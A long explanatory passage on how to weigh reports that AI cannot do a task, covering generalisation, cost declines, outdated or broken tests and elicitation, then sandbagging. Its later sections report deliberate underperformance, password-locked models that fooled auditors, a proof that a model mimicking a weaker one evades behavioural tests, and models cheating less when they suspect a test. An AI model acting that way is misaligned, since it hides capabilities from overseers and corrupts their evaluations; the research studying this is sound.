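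### What the laboratories buy

Laboratories' spending on training may also show what they believe. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. The tasks and the software that scores them are called environments, and laboratories buy some of them from specialist companies. Reed cites an account by one supplier, Mechanize, in which one engineer spends about a week on each environment to correct one failure seen in a leading model.

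Reed argues that nobody would need to pay for skills one at a time if models generalised well. A model that had learned to handle invoices, for example, would also handle expense claims. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues that laboratories build in the skills they hope to sell because they expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disagrees. According to Reed, he compares reinforcement learning with the early days of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide range of web pages in 2019, and it picked up some abilities that nobody had set out to teach it. On this view, a laboratory buys many environments to get a model to generalise, because the model needs variety before it can learn what the tasks have in common. Reed finds the analogy weak.

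A laboratory can have good reason to buy a training environment even if its model generalises well. At $300,000 a year, an engineer's week costs about $6,000. Suppose a skill is worth $1 million to the laboratory and the model would reach 95% of that value through generalisation alone. The missing 5% is worth $50,000, so the laboratory should still buy an environment that takes an engineer a week to build. The purchase shows that the missing part of the skill was worth more than $6,000. It doesn't show whether the model generalises badly or generalises well with small gaps.

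Reed also argues from silence. In May 2026, after well over a year of heavy investment in reinforcement learning, Reed had seen no compelling evidence that it generalises widely, and would have expected the companies to show some by then if it did. The argument has some force, because a convincing demonstration would impress investors and customers. But wide generalisation is hard to demonstrate to outsiders, who don't know what was in the training data and so can't tell whether a skill transferred from other tasks or came from data bought to teach it.

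If Reed is right that models generalise poorly, a model is good only at what someone has paid to teach it. The lack of a demonstration on a neglected task then mostly shows that nobody paid, and a laboratory willing to spend a year on the task might still succeed. If models generalise well, an ordinary customer could get the same result with a good prompt. Trying would be cheap and many people could do it, so a long absence of demonstrations would be strong evidence that models lack the ability. People who cite poor generalisation as a reason to doubt AI should therefore be more careful about arguing from missing demonstrations, at least for tasks that no laboratory has trained for.

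### The falling price of an attempt

An attempt that was too expensive last year may be affordable now. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for $0.0004 a question.

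With the AI bill at a thirteenth of its old level, the $20,000 attempt costs about $1,540 if all the money went on AI. The last column of this table assumes that half went on people's time, which got no cheaper, so the new cost is about $10,770.

| Share of the $10 million kept | Chance needed at $20,000 | Chance needed at $1,540 | Chance needed at $10,770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 0.015% | 0.11% |
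| 2.2% | 9% | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 20% | 1.5% | 10.8% |

A person who keeps 1% of the gain can now justify an attempt that is very unlikely to succeed if AI is the whole cost, but still needs better than a one-in-ten chance of success if labour is half the cost.

GitHub's rewrite shows how much labour can matter. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The $120,000 comes to 15 cents per line of code, but it leaves out the wages of the people involved, and InfoQ mentions human review and 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for approval).

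For comparison, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes the software company Sentry's conversion of 95,000 lines from JavaScript to the related language TypeScript in 2021. It took about ten engineers a year and a half, at an estimated cost of $2–4 million, or $21–42 a line. Suppose GitHub had also needed ten full-time engineers, at the same $300,000 a year each. Their wages for 14.5 weeks would be about $840,000, bringing the cost of the whole job to only about $1.20 a line. The two jobs were too different for the ratio to mean much, but the saving is too large to be explained by the missing wages. On those assumptions, AI would account for only an eighth of GitHub's total cost, so cutting the AI bill 13-fold would make the next such rewrite only about 12% cheaper.

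The 13-fold figure averages very different cases. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases it on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye find that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. The range across tests is wider in research cited by *The Price of Progress* (2025), where the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another.

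All these figures describe things that AI can already do. Someone attempting a task that no model has done will probably want the newest model. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold. Falling prices therefore help most with tasks that nobody tried last year but that the best model then could have done. For a task that only this month's best model can do, the first attempt may cost more than any attempt last year.

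Falling prices can even prolong the absence of a demonstration. If prices fall 13-fold a year, waiting six months cuts a $20,000 AI bill to about $5,500. Someone who fears that a rival will get there first can't risk waiting, but a hobbyist or an academic with no rivals may sensibly put the attempt off, and can do so again six months later for the same reason.

Once the price has fallen and people have had time to notice, continued silence is stronger evidence that a task isn't feasible. Suppose twenty firms could attempt a feasible task and each would keep 1% of the gain. If an attempt costs $20,000, each firm has a 0.5% chance of being confident enough to try. If it costs $1,540, that chance is 10%. If the firms decide independently, the chance that at least one tries rises from about 10% to 88%. Assume, as in the earlier example of a profitable task, a 90% chance that an attempt succeeds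 and a 90% chance that a success becomes public. Silence at the old price then lowers a 50% probability of feasibility only to 48%, while silence at the new price lowers it to 22%. Silence from the years before the price fell remains weak evidence, because almost nobody had a reason to try then.

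## Was a reported failure a fair test?

When a published paper reports that an AI failed at a task, how much the failure counts depends on the probability *s* that the test would have produced a success if the task were feasible. As with silence, a failure multiplies the odds of feasibility by 1 − *s*. If *s* is only 0.3, perhaps because the testers used a weak model or gave it too little time, a failure lowers a 50% probability of feasibility only to about 41%.

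Reading such a paper is therefore mostly a matter of estimating *s*, and many papers leave out the details that a reader would need.

### How far behind the published record is

Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit found that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, also measured how good the tested models were. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model and puts GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from that of the strongest model publicly available on the test date. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About 17% of the papers had tested the strongest model available.

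The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test date. Most papers don't say when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that state their test date and used a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be unusual in other ways, but the two figures are close, which suggests that many researchers tested earlier than the audit assumed and that their models were less outdated at the time than the headline figure implies.

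Slow publication harms the reader as much as a poor choice of model does. The median gap between the tested model and the best model on the day of publication is 14.84 points. The gap is growing by about 4 points a year under the main assumption, and it grew in every field the audit covered.

Some of the models are very old. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. But only 174 of those 810 papers name such a model. Most of the others say just "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

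Papers also report little about how the model was set up. Of 1,044 abstracts on models that can reason at length, 2.2% report whether reasoning was turned on. Full texts give more detail, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools report whether the model had access to them. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied to their model. The odds that an abstract generalises about "AI" have risen by about 23% a year.

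Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the tests, so their results don't show that better models would have succeeded. Papers with negative conclusions used models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This counts against the idea that outdated models caused most of the failures, because the negative papers should then have used models further behind the frontier. But it doesn't show that the failures were fair tests, since authors choose the task as well as the model, and an old model may fail at a hard task that a new one could do.

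An old success is usually safer to rely on than an old failure, because newer models can do most of what older ones could. But *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### When the test itself is broken

A current model can fail a task because nobody could have passed it. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. Before releasing version 2.0, its makers had people and language models review the tasks and look for ways to cheat. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues still found 28 tasks that needed repair (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). In more than half of them, the instructions didn't match what the grading software checked. For example, the grader for a task about optimising a database query rejected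 any solution that changed the database file at all, though the instructions never mentioned this. Other tasks had broken since release because they relied on websites or software packages that had changed. Some allowed so little memory or time that even the reference solution could run into the limit.

The repairs raised accuracy by more than 10 points in some cases. The trend across 19 agents implies a gain of about 4 points for an agent that started at 50%. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents would have failed them anyway. The defects had therefore mainly hidden the abilities of the stronger agents, which are the ones that matter for whether any AI can do a task.

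Time limits can hide ability too. On the repaired version, more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one scaffold than with another, mostly because the first was slower. The difference disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well an agent can write tasks of the right difficulty for training another model. The agent can learn how hard a draft task is only by running the other model on it, and it needs time to do this and adjust the draft. kimi-k3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The two sets of runs differed in a few other respects, and there were only 24 tasks, but scores rose in all three groups of tasks. Someone who saw only the 45-minute result could easily have concluded that kimi-k3 was bad at writing such tasks.

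### How better elicitation raises performance

Even when the test is sound and the model is current, the testers may not have elicited the model's best performance. One way to measure the effect of elicitation is to estimate how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the gains can be comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much training compute, a range that covers several quite different methods.

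The easiest improvement is a better prompt. A language model continues the text in front of it, and a bare question tends to bring out a quick, ordinary answer. A careful answer becomes more likely if the prompt states the goal, shows the required format and tells the model to plan or to split up the problem, though the model itself hasn't changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning is the best-known technique. A good prompt also prevents misunderstandings, since a model can't be expected to meet an unstated requirement. It is hard to measure how much a better prompt helps by itself because testers often change the prompt and the tools together.

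Tools and scaffolds help by giving the model feedback. On its own, a model only produces text. A scaffold picks out the commands in that text, runs them, and adds the results to what the model reads next. If the model's program crashes, the model can read the error message and fix the program, which it could not do without the scaffold. A scaffold can also replace the record of the early part of a long job with a summary, so that the model can keep working after the full record has become too long for it to read.

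AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared simple scaffolds with the best ones available on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. The advantage of the best scaffolds peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The effect can be larger for small models, and some scaffolds nearly doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score. But a more complex scaffold can also hurt performance. On one set of agent tasks, GPT-4 did noticeably worse with two popular open-source scaffolds from 2023 than with a very basic one.

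Extra attempts help because models are inconsistent. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent tries has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Different models also fail on different questions. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question. Using the best model for each question would have cut the error rate by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. Also picking the best of several runs would have cut it by 82%.

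These percentages sound larger than they are. The 54% is an average over benchmarks, and on some of them the best model was already right more than 95% of the time, so a handful of corrected answers removed most of the errors. In terms of accuracy, choosing the best model for each question raised the average from 82.4% to 88.8%. On Terminal-Bench, which is closer to real work, it cut errors by only 13.9%. The 82% also assumes a perfect judge that picks out the right answer at no cost. (Most of the authors work at Martian, a company that makes software for choosing between models.)

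That assumption is reasonable for a proof that a computer can check. But a hospital that gets 50 different diagnoses, one of which is right, is no better off unless it can tell which one is right.

Models can also do better if they can work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 on five benchmarks, with much larger budgets than usual and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In the table, the usual budget is the top of the range that published tests allow. Gains are in percentage points, except HealthBench's gain from the larger budget, which is in benchmark points.

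| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
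| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some successes twice. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

On the two software benchmarks, the extra tokens barely helped because the usual budgets were already large. A larger budget would matter more for a paper that allowed only 1 million tokens, since AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench the usual budget was small, but models had little use for a larger one. So a small budget makes a test unfair only if the model would have benefited from more tokens.

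The gains from repeated submissions also need careful interpretation. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In half of the runs, the testers also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with that information and 9.3 without it. This is a realistic test for programming, where a programmer whose code has to pass automatic tests gets similar feedback, but a doctor making a diagnosis usually doesn't get it.

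Letting models work longer has its largest effects in cybersecurity. AISI describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work can take billions, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens.

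Budgets of this size aren't expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models couldn't do them. AISI warns that this pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

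Finally, testers can change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, usually on examples of the work they want. Developers do much of this before release, because after its first round of training a model has learned only to continue text and makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the success rate of a simple agent from 5% to 30% on a set of 195 tasks, about as large a gain as that from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Adding better prompts, more tools and a second model to choose among eight possible actions at every step raised it to 38%, though this last gain could be due to chance. The 5% may be too low, since the testers spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without the further training.

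The right training data can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task. *Position*, a 2026 paper on AI governance by Goemans, Altman and colleagues, cites 2023 research by Tom Davidson and others in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computing would. A university team can rarely train a company's closed model on such data. But a task counts as "feasible" if a rich laboratory could get a model to do it within a year, so a failure without fine-tuning is much weaker evidence that the task is infeasible than that today's customers can't get it done.

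Shortcomings in a setup can compound. If nine flaws in a test each independently cut a model's performance by a tenth, only 39% of it would remain. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this by starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a version of SWE-bench and going down in nine steps to 9.9% on a hypothetical, badly run test. The exact 9.9% figure means little, because they estimated six of the steps from other comparisons and the other three also switch to an older model. The effects also aren't independent in practice, since a good scaffold can make up for a poor prompt.

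### Is the elicitation gap shrinking?

Researchers disagree about whether model developers now draw out nearly everything their models can do. If they do, a failure in a competent test is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Some think the gap has shrunk, or at least not grown, since GPT-4. They argue that after a developer has spent heavily on reinforcement learning, an outsider with a clever prompt shouldn't find much that the training missed. On this view, someone who spends lavishly on each task might get the performance that everyone else will have 6 to 12 months later, but this would be too expensive to be practical. They accept that developers may have neglected messy work whose results are hard to check. As a rough ceiling for that work, they suggest assuming that with better elicitation a model would do it as well as it does the tasks it trained on.

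Others reply that people have underestimated this gap before. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of the things that users later got it to do. Being unable to name an untapped ability of today's models is weak evidence that there are none, because finding such abilities takes years and many people. Goemans and colleagues add that simple aids such as standard tools matter less as models improve, while complex multi-agent systems may matter more. They cite a new method of using extra computing power that let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

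The evidence on scaffolds mildly favours the first side. The advantage of the best scaffolds on SWE-bench peaked in late 2024 and has since shown signs of shrinking. AISI can't tell whether this is because models need scaffolds less, because scores were nearing the top of the benchmark, or because scaffold builders hadn't caught up with the newest models. The GPT-4 experiment also fits, since a lot of work on top of OpenAI's training added little.

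The evidence on budgets favours the second side, at least on cost. AISI had estimated that, at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, the time horizon on its cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months. An increase from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at that rate. The first side predicted a gain of roughly this size from lavish spending, but a run costs only around $10, which is not impractical.

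Part of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed. At the budgets developers use in training, prompting may reveal little further capability. But newer models gain more from additional computing than older ones do, so the gap between their performance at a small fixed budget and at a large one has been growing. AISI found that progress on its cyber tasks over the past year looks about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. These results come from fields in which an agent can check its own work, so they are much weaker evidence about a job like shopkeeping.

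Testers could settle much of this by rerunning the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago with today's prompts, scaffolds and budgets. If the old models come close to current ones, the old tests missed a lot, and current tests probably do too. If they barely improve, most of the progress came from training, and the old failures were fair. Testers would have to compare the models at equal cost, and on messy work as well as code. The budget study by McFadyen and colleagues is a partial version of this experiment. Its two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets than most of the later ones, so more computing alone didn't let them catch up. This is some evidence that the old failures were fair, although the study used one simple scaffold and didn't try to find the best setup for each model.

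For now, a leading model's failure on a short coding or mathematics problem, given a generous budget, should be taken seriously, much more so than a failure on a week-long project or on work that no laboratory has trained models to do.

### A checklist for reading "AI can't do this"

Assuming the task is feasible, a rough value for *s* is the product of three probabilities: that the tested model was strong enough, that such a model would have succeeded with the help and budget it got, and that the grader would have accepted the success. For an old model in a basic setup, these might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which makes *s* 0.27, so the failure lowers the probability of feasibility only from 50% to 42%. For a careful test of the best current model, they might be 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, which lowers it from 50% to 24%. The probability that the model was strong enough is below 1 even for the best model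 because "feasible" allows a year of further work.

These questions help with the estimates:

1. Which model did the authors test, in which version, and when? Gringras and Salahshoor want every paper to state the exact version, the range of AI systems its claims cover and, where it applies, whether reasoning was on. They reckon this would take about two sentences. If the paper says only "ChatGPT", assume the model was a weak one.

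2. Was there a better model at the time, and is there a better one now? If so, look for a newer test before relying on this one. At about $10 for a long run, it may even be possible to try a few of the tasks yourself.

3. Did the model have what a person would have had? Few people could write a working program without ever running it, or answer an obscure factual question without looking anything up.

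4. Did the runs end because the model gave its answer or because it hit a limit? If scores were still rising when the budget ran out, the result is only a lower bound. Compare the budget with the time a person would need. For a day's work, 1 million tokens is probably far too little.

5. How many tries did the model get, and does the claim require reliability? A model that succeeds one time in five will usually fail a single try.

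6. Has anyone passed this test under the same limits? A person or a reference solution should have got through the same grader. If nobody has, the test may be broken.

7. How hard did the authors work on the setup? Ideally they improved the prompts and the scaffold on separate practice tasks until more work stopped helping. An afternoon's effort by people who expected the model to fail is poor evidence about what a motivated laboratory could do.

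8. Did anyone read the failed runs? A score of zero looks the same whether the model misunderstood the problem, lost a password, refused to help or underperformed on purpose.

9. Does the conclusion go further than the test? Rewrite it with the model, the setup and the date included, and see whether it still says anything about what the best systems can do.

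## Could the model be holding back?

A sound test of a current model can still mislead if the model fails a task it could have done. This is called sandbagging, a term from sport for playing below one's real ability to gain an advantage later. Developers can also understate what their models do, but a sandbagging model may mislead its own developer.

When a model tries a task and fails, either it lacks the skill or the testers didn't draw it out. A model that refuses usually says so, and testers can count refusals separately. A sandbagging model deliberately gives a poor answer that looks like an honest failure. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, it still has the capability, but its score measures only how it performs when it isn't trying.

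A model can also perform below its ability without planning to. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2022 finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could have given better answers, but nothing suggests a plan to hide them. Developers could also cause hidden underperformance by accident, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A developer might try to remove a dangerous skill but only suppress it, or might train a model to stop refusing and find that it answers badly instead.

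### What a model would need

To hold back only on tests, a model has to tell them from ordinary use. Otherwise it would also do badly for customers, and the developer would probably notice and retrain it. But a model that holds back on every question about dangerous chemistry only has to recognise the subject.

Something must also lead the model to underperform, such as an instruction, an incentive it comes across during the task, or a preference left over from training. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes an experiment by Tice and others in which the prompt told Mistral Large to do its best, but a developer's note gave it an incentive to underperform. It got about two-thirds of 30 school maths problems right. When the researchers deleted a phrase saying that someone was monitoring its answers, it returned to full performance. In a similar experiment from 2024, Claude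 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appear to have deliberately underperformed to pursue a goal they had acquired in training. So models can underperform without being told to, at least in situations that researchers designed to encourage it.

Finally, the model needs enough control to fail plausibly. On questions with four options, guessing gets 25% right, so a model that scores 5% over hundreds of questions must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them. To be convincing, it has to make the same mistakes as a weaker model, about as often. Taylor and colleagues found that a model instructed to underperform sometimes made obviously intentional errors. They think today's models probably couldn't reliably sandbag undetected without special training, though they offer no strong assurance of this.

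### Hiding an ability and getting it back

Natural cases of sandbagging are hard to study because someone who sees a low score doesn't know whether the model has a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with hidden abilities they knew about. They trained a fairly capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the full performance without the password. Their tasks included 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 maths problems and 15,439 multiple-choice questions.

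On tasks with long answers, such as programming, further training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a complete solution. Training on one type of problem also recovered performance on others, even those locked behind a different password. But when the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, training on good explanations never brought the model up to its performance with the password.

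*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and others, compared password locks with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Mahran reports that better prompts recovered abilities hidden by either method on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only further training recovered the circuit-broken model's ability.

In both studies the researchers knew there was something to recover. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a contest in which the investigators did not know this. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. One model, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on a broad range of tasks unless it received a password. Another, Oak, did so only on hacking exercises.

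The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small model, padded to look larger. The blue team suspected it partly because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly. Three of the models were honest, so calling all five honest would have got three right. The team put the chance that each honest model was sandbagging at over 90%, and the only model they said they were confident should be deployed, Cedar, was sandbagging. Another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, raised their score to two out of five.

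| Method | Cedar (underperformed broadly) | Oak (underperformed on hacking) | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
| Different prompts | Little gain | 8 points on hacking | Often gained as much as Cedar |
| Reading internal activity for signs of deception | Clear signs on many tasks | No useful signal | False alarms |
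| Training on one correct example of the same task | Full recovery | Full recovery, tried only after the contest | Sometimes gained about 10 points |
| Training on an example of another task | Large gains | No gain on hacking | Some gains |
| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Earlier researchers sometimes recovered a hidden skill by training a model not to refuse, but they often used data much closer to the tested tasks.

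Adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also gave mixed results. The idea is that noise may break whatever makes the model underperform before it breaks the skill itself. Mahran reports that in experiments by Tice and others, noise raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark when the model had been told to underperform. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after the contest. The best score with noise was on average 9% above the model's usual score on tasks where it was sandbagging and 4% above on tasks where it wasn't, but the results varied too much to tell the two kinds of task apart reliably.

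Training on a correct example was much better at recovering hidden skills than at identifying which models were hiding them. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a science test after this training, and the blue team wrongly kept suspecting it. Extra training can correct both deliberate underperformance and ordinary poor elicitation, so someone who only wants to know whether AI can do a task doesn't need to determine which one occurred.

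The training may also teach the model something new. Training on one example raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13. That would be a problem for measuring how much Oak had hidden, but it matters less for judging whether a task is feasible, since the feasibility standard allows a year of further training.

These results may make recovery look too easy. The red team trained underperformance directly into the models, and a model that had its own reasons to fail might resist retraining. Such a model might also be easier to detect if it had to work out its strategy in writing. Cedar and Oak were both versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and the study had only one blue team, so its results can't establish a general success rate for any method.

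### Why one correct answer can be enough

Training on an example changes a model's weights so that the example's text becomes more likely. A model that can't program usually needs many examples to learn how. A password-locked model can already program but has a habit of not doing so, and weakening that habit takes a smaller change to the weights than learning to program. This is probably why training on a single solution works so well. One solution isn't enough to teach a model to program, so when training on it raises the model's score on hundreds of different problems, the model must have had most of the skill beforehand.

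The method depends on having good, correct answers to train on. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on solutions by Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but never reached their own full ability, however many solutions they saw. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people testing it, training it on their best examples may also fail to bring out its full ability.

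If nobody has a correct answer but people or software can recognise one, testers can use reinforcement learning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden performance this way, provided they could start from reasonably good examples. But the method needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If 1% of attempts succeed, 1,000 attempts give about ten. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, whether it can't do the task or is holding back.

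Both methods fail when nobody can grade the answer, as when the task is to propose a research programme whose value will become clear only in ten years. Testers could train the model on tasks they can grade and hope that it stops underperforming on the others too. This worked for Cedar but not for Oak. An example from a general reasoning test raised Oak's score on that test by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might perform well only where it can tell that its answers are easy to check.

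Testers can still use reinforcement learning on unsolved mathematics problems, even with no solution to train on, because a computer can check a proposed proof. But for a business strategy or a new scientific theory, they may have neither a correct example nor a reliable grader.

### What behaviour alone can prove

In an October 2026 paper, Mahran uses what the paper calls a partition theory to ask what a test can establish if the evaluator only watches how a model behaves and doesn't alter it. An agent, whether a person or a model, can't tell all inputs apart. The theory groups inputs that look the same to the agent, and the full set of these groups is the agent's partition. Formally, an agent *A* has a perception function *P*, and two inputs *s* and *s′* belong to the same group when *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s′*). The main assumption is that an agent's reply depends on an input only through *P*,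 so the agent replies in the same way to everything in a group.

A model that can't distinguish two inputs that need different answers can't hide this from an evaluator who tries both, because it must answer both in the same way and so gets at least one wrong. But a model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and perhaps more, can hide any extra ability by ignoring the additional distinctions and answering as a less perceptive model would.

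In one of Mahran's examples, an evaluator checks only the final digit of worked solutions. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, so with ten possible digits there are 20 possible solutions. The evaluator sends one and accepts any reply with the same final digit. A model that misreads 8 as 3 must fail on one of those digits. A model that can spot flawed reasoning can reply as if it had read only the digit, and it then passes all 20 tests, just as a model that can't follow the reasoning at all would.

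A more perceptive evaluator could also read the reasoning and require replies that reflect it. If the model passes, it has shown it can tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning. If it keeps answering by the digit alone, it fails in the same way as the weaker model, so the evaluator still can't tell the two apart.

Behaviour can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but it can establish a maximum only if the model cooperates by passing whenever it can. If a strong model imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator who relies on their answers can tell them apart, even by asking harder questions. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability is assuming that the model cooperated.

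The proofs rely on strong assumptions. The model must carry no memory from one test to the next and always give the same reply to the same input, with any random choices counted as part of the input. If the evaluator can't control those choices, a model that confuses two inputs may pass both tests by luck, with a probability of at most 1/4, or 1/4ᵐ if the evaluator tries each input *m* times. The theory also treats distinctions as all or nothing, although real models confuse things by degrees. To be sure of exposing a weakness, the evaluator has to test the exact pair of inputs that the model confuses, and the theory doesn't show how many tests it would take to find one.

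The imitation also has to be perfect. A model would need to know how the weaker model behaves and work out its answer every time, and Mahran doesn't show that any real model can do this. The bound applies to what a model can distinguish, which is necessary for skill but not sufficient. For example, a program that only copies its input distinguishes every input but can do nothing useful. The theory doesn't cover retraining a model or adding noise to its weights, because each produces a different model, so Taylor and colleagues could recover Cedar's hidden ability without contradicting the theorem.

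The result about perfect imitation is close to a truism, since nobody can tell two systems apart by their answers if all their answers are the same. Other researchers had already said in 2024 that tests give only lower bounds on ability, but their reason was that testers may not have tried hard enough. Mahran adds that questioning the model harder can't solve the problem. The theorem is only about proof, though, so a failed test can still be evidence that a model lacks an ability. The theory also gives no estimate of how likely a model is to hold back.

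### Suspecting a test

Current models often suspect they are being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of the runs of one AISI test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated. Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness a few months earlier, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

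A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this by examining its models' internal activity and having another model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it was judged to have done so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much.

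*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). The author calls the work very tentative. The result shows better conduct under observation, not a hidden skill.

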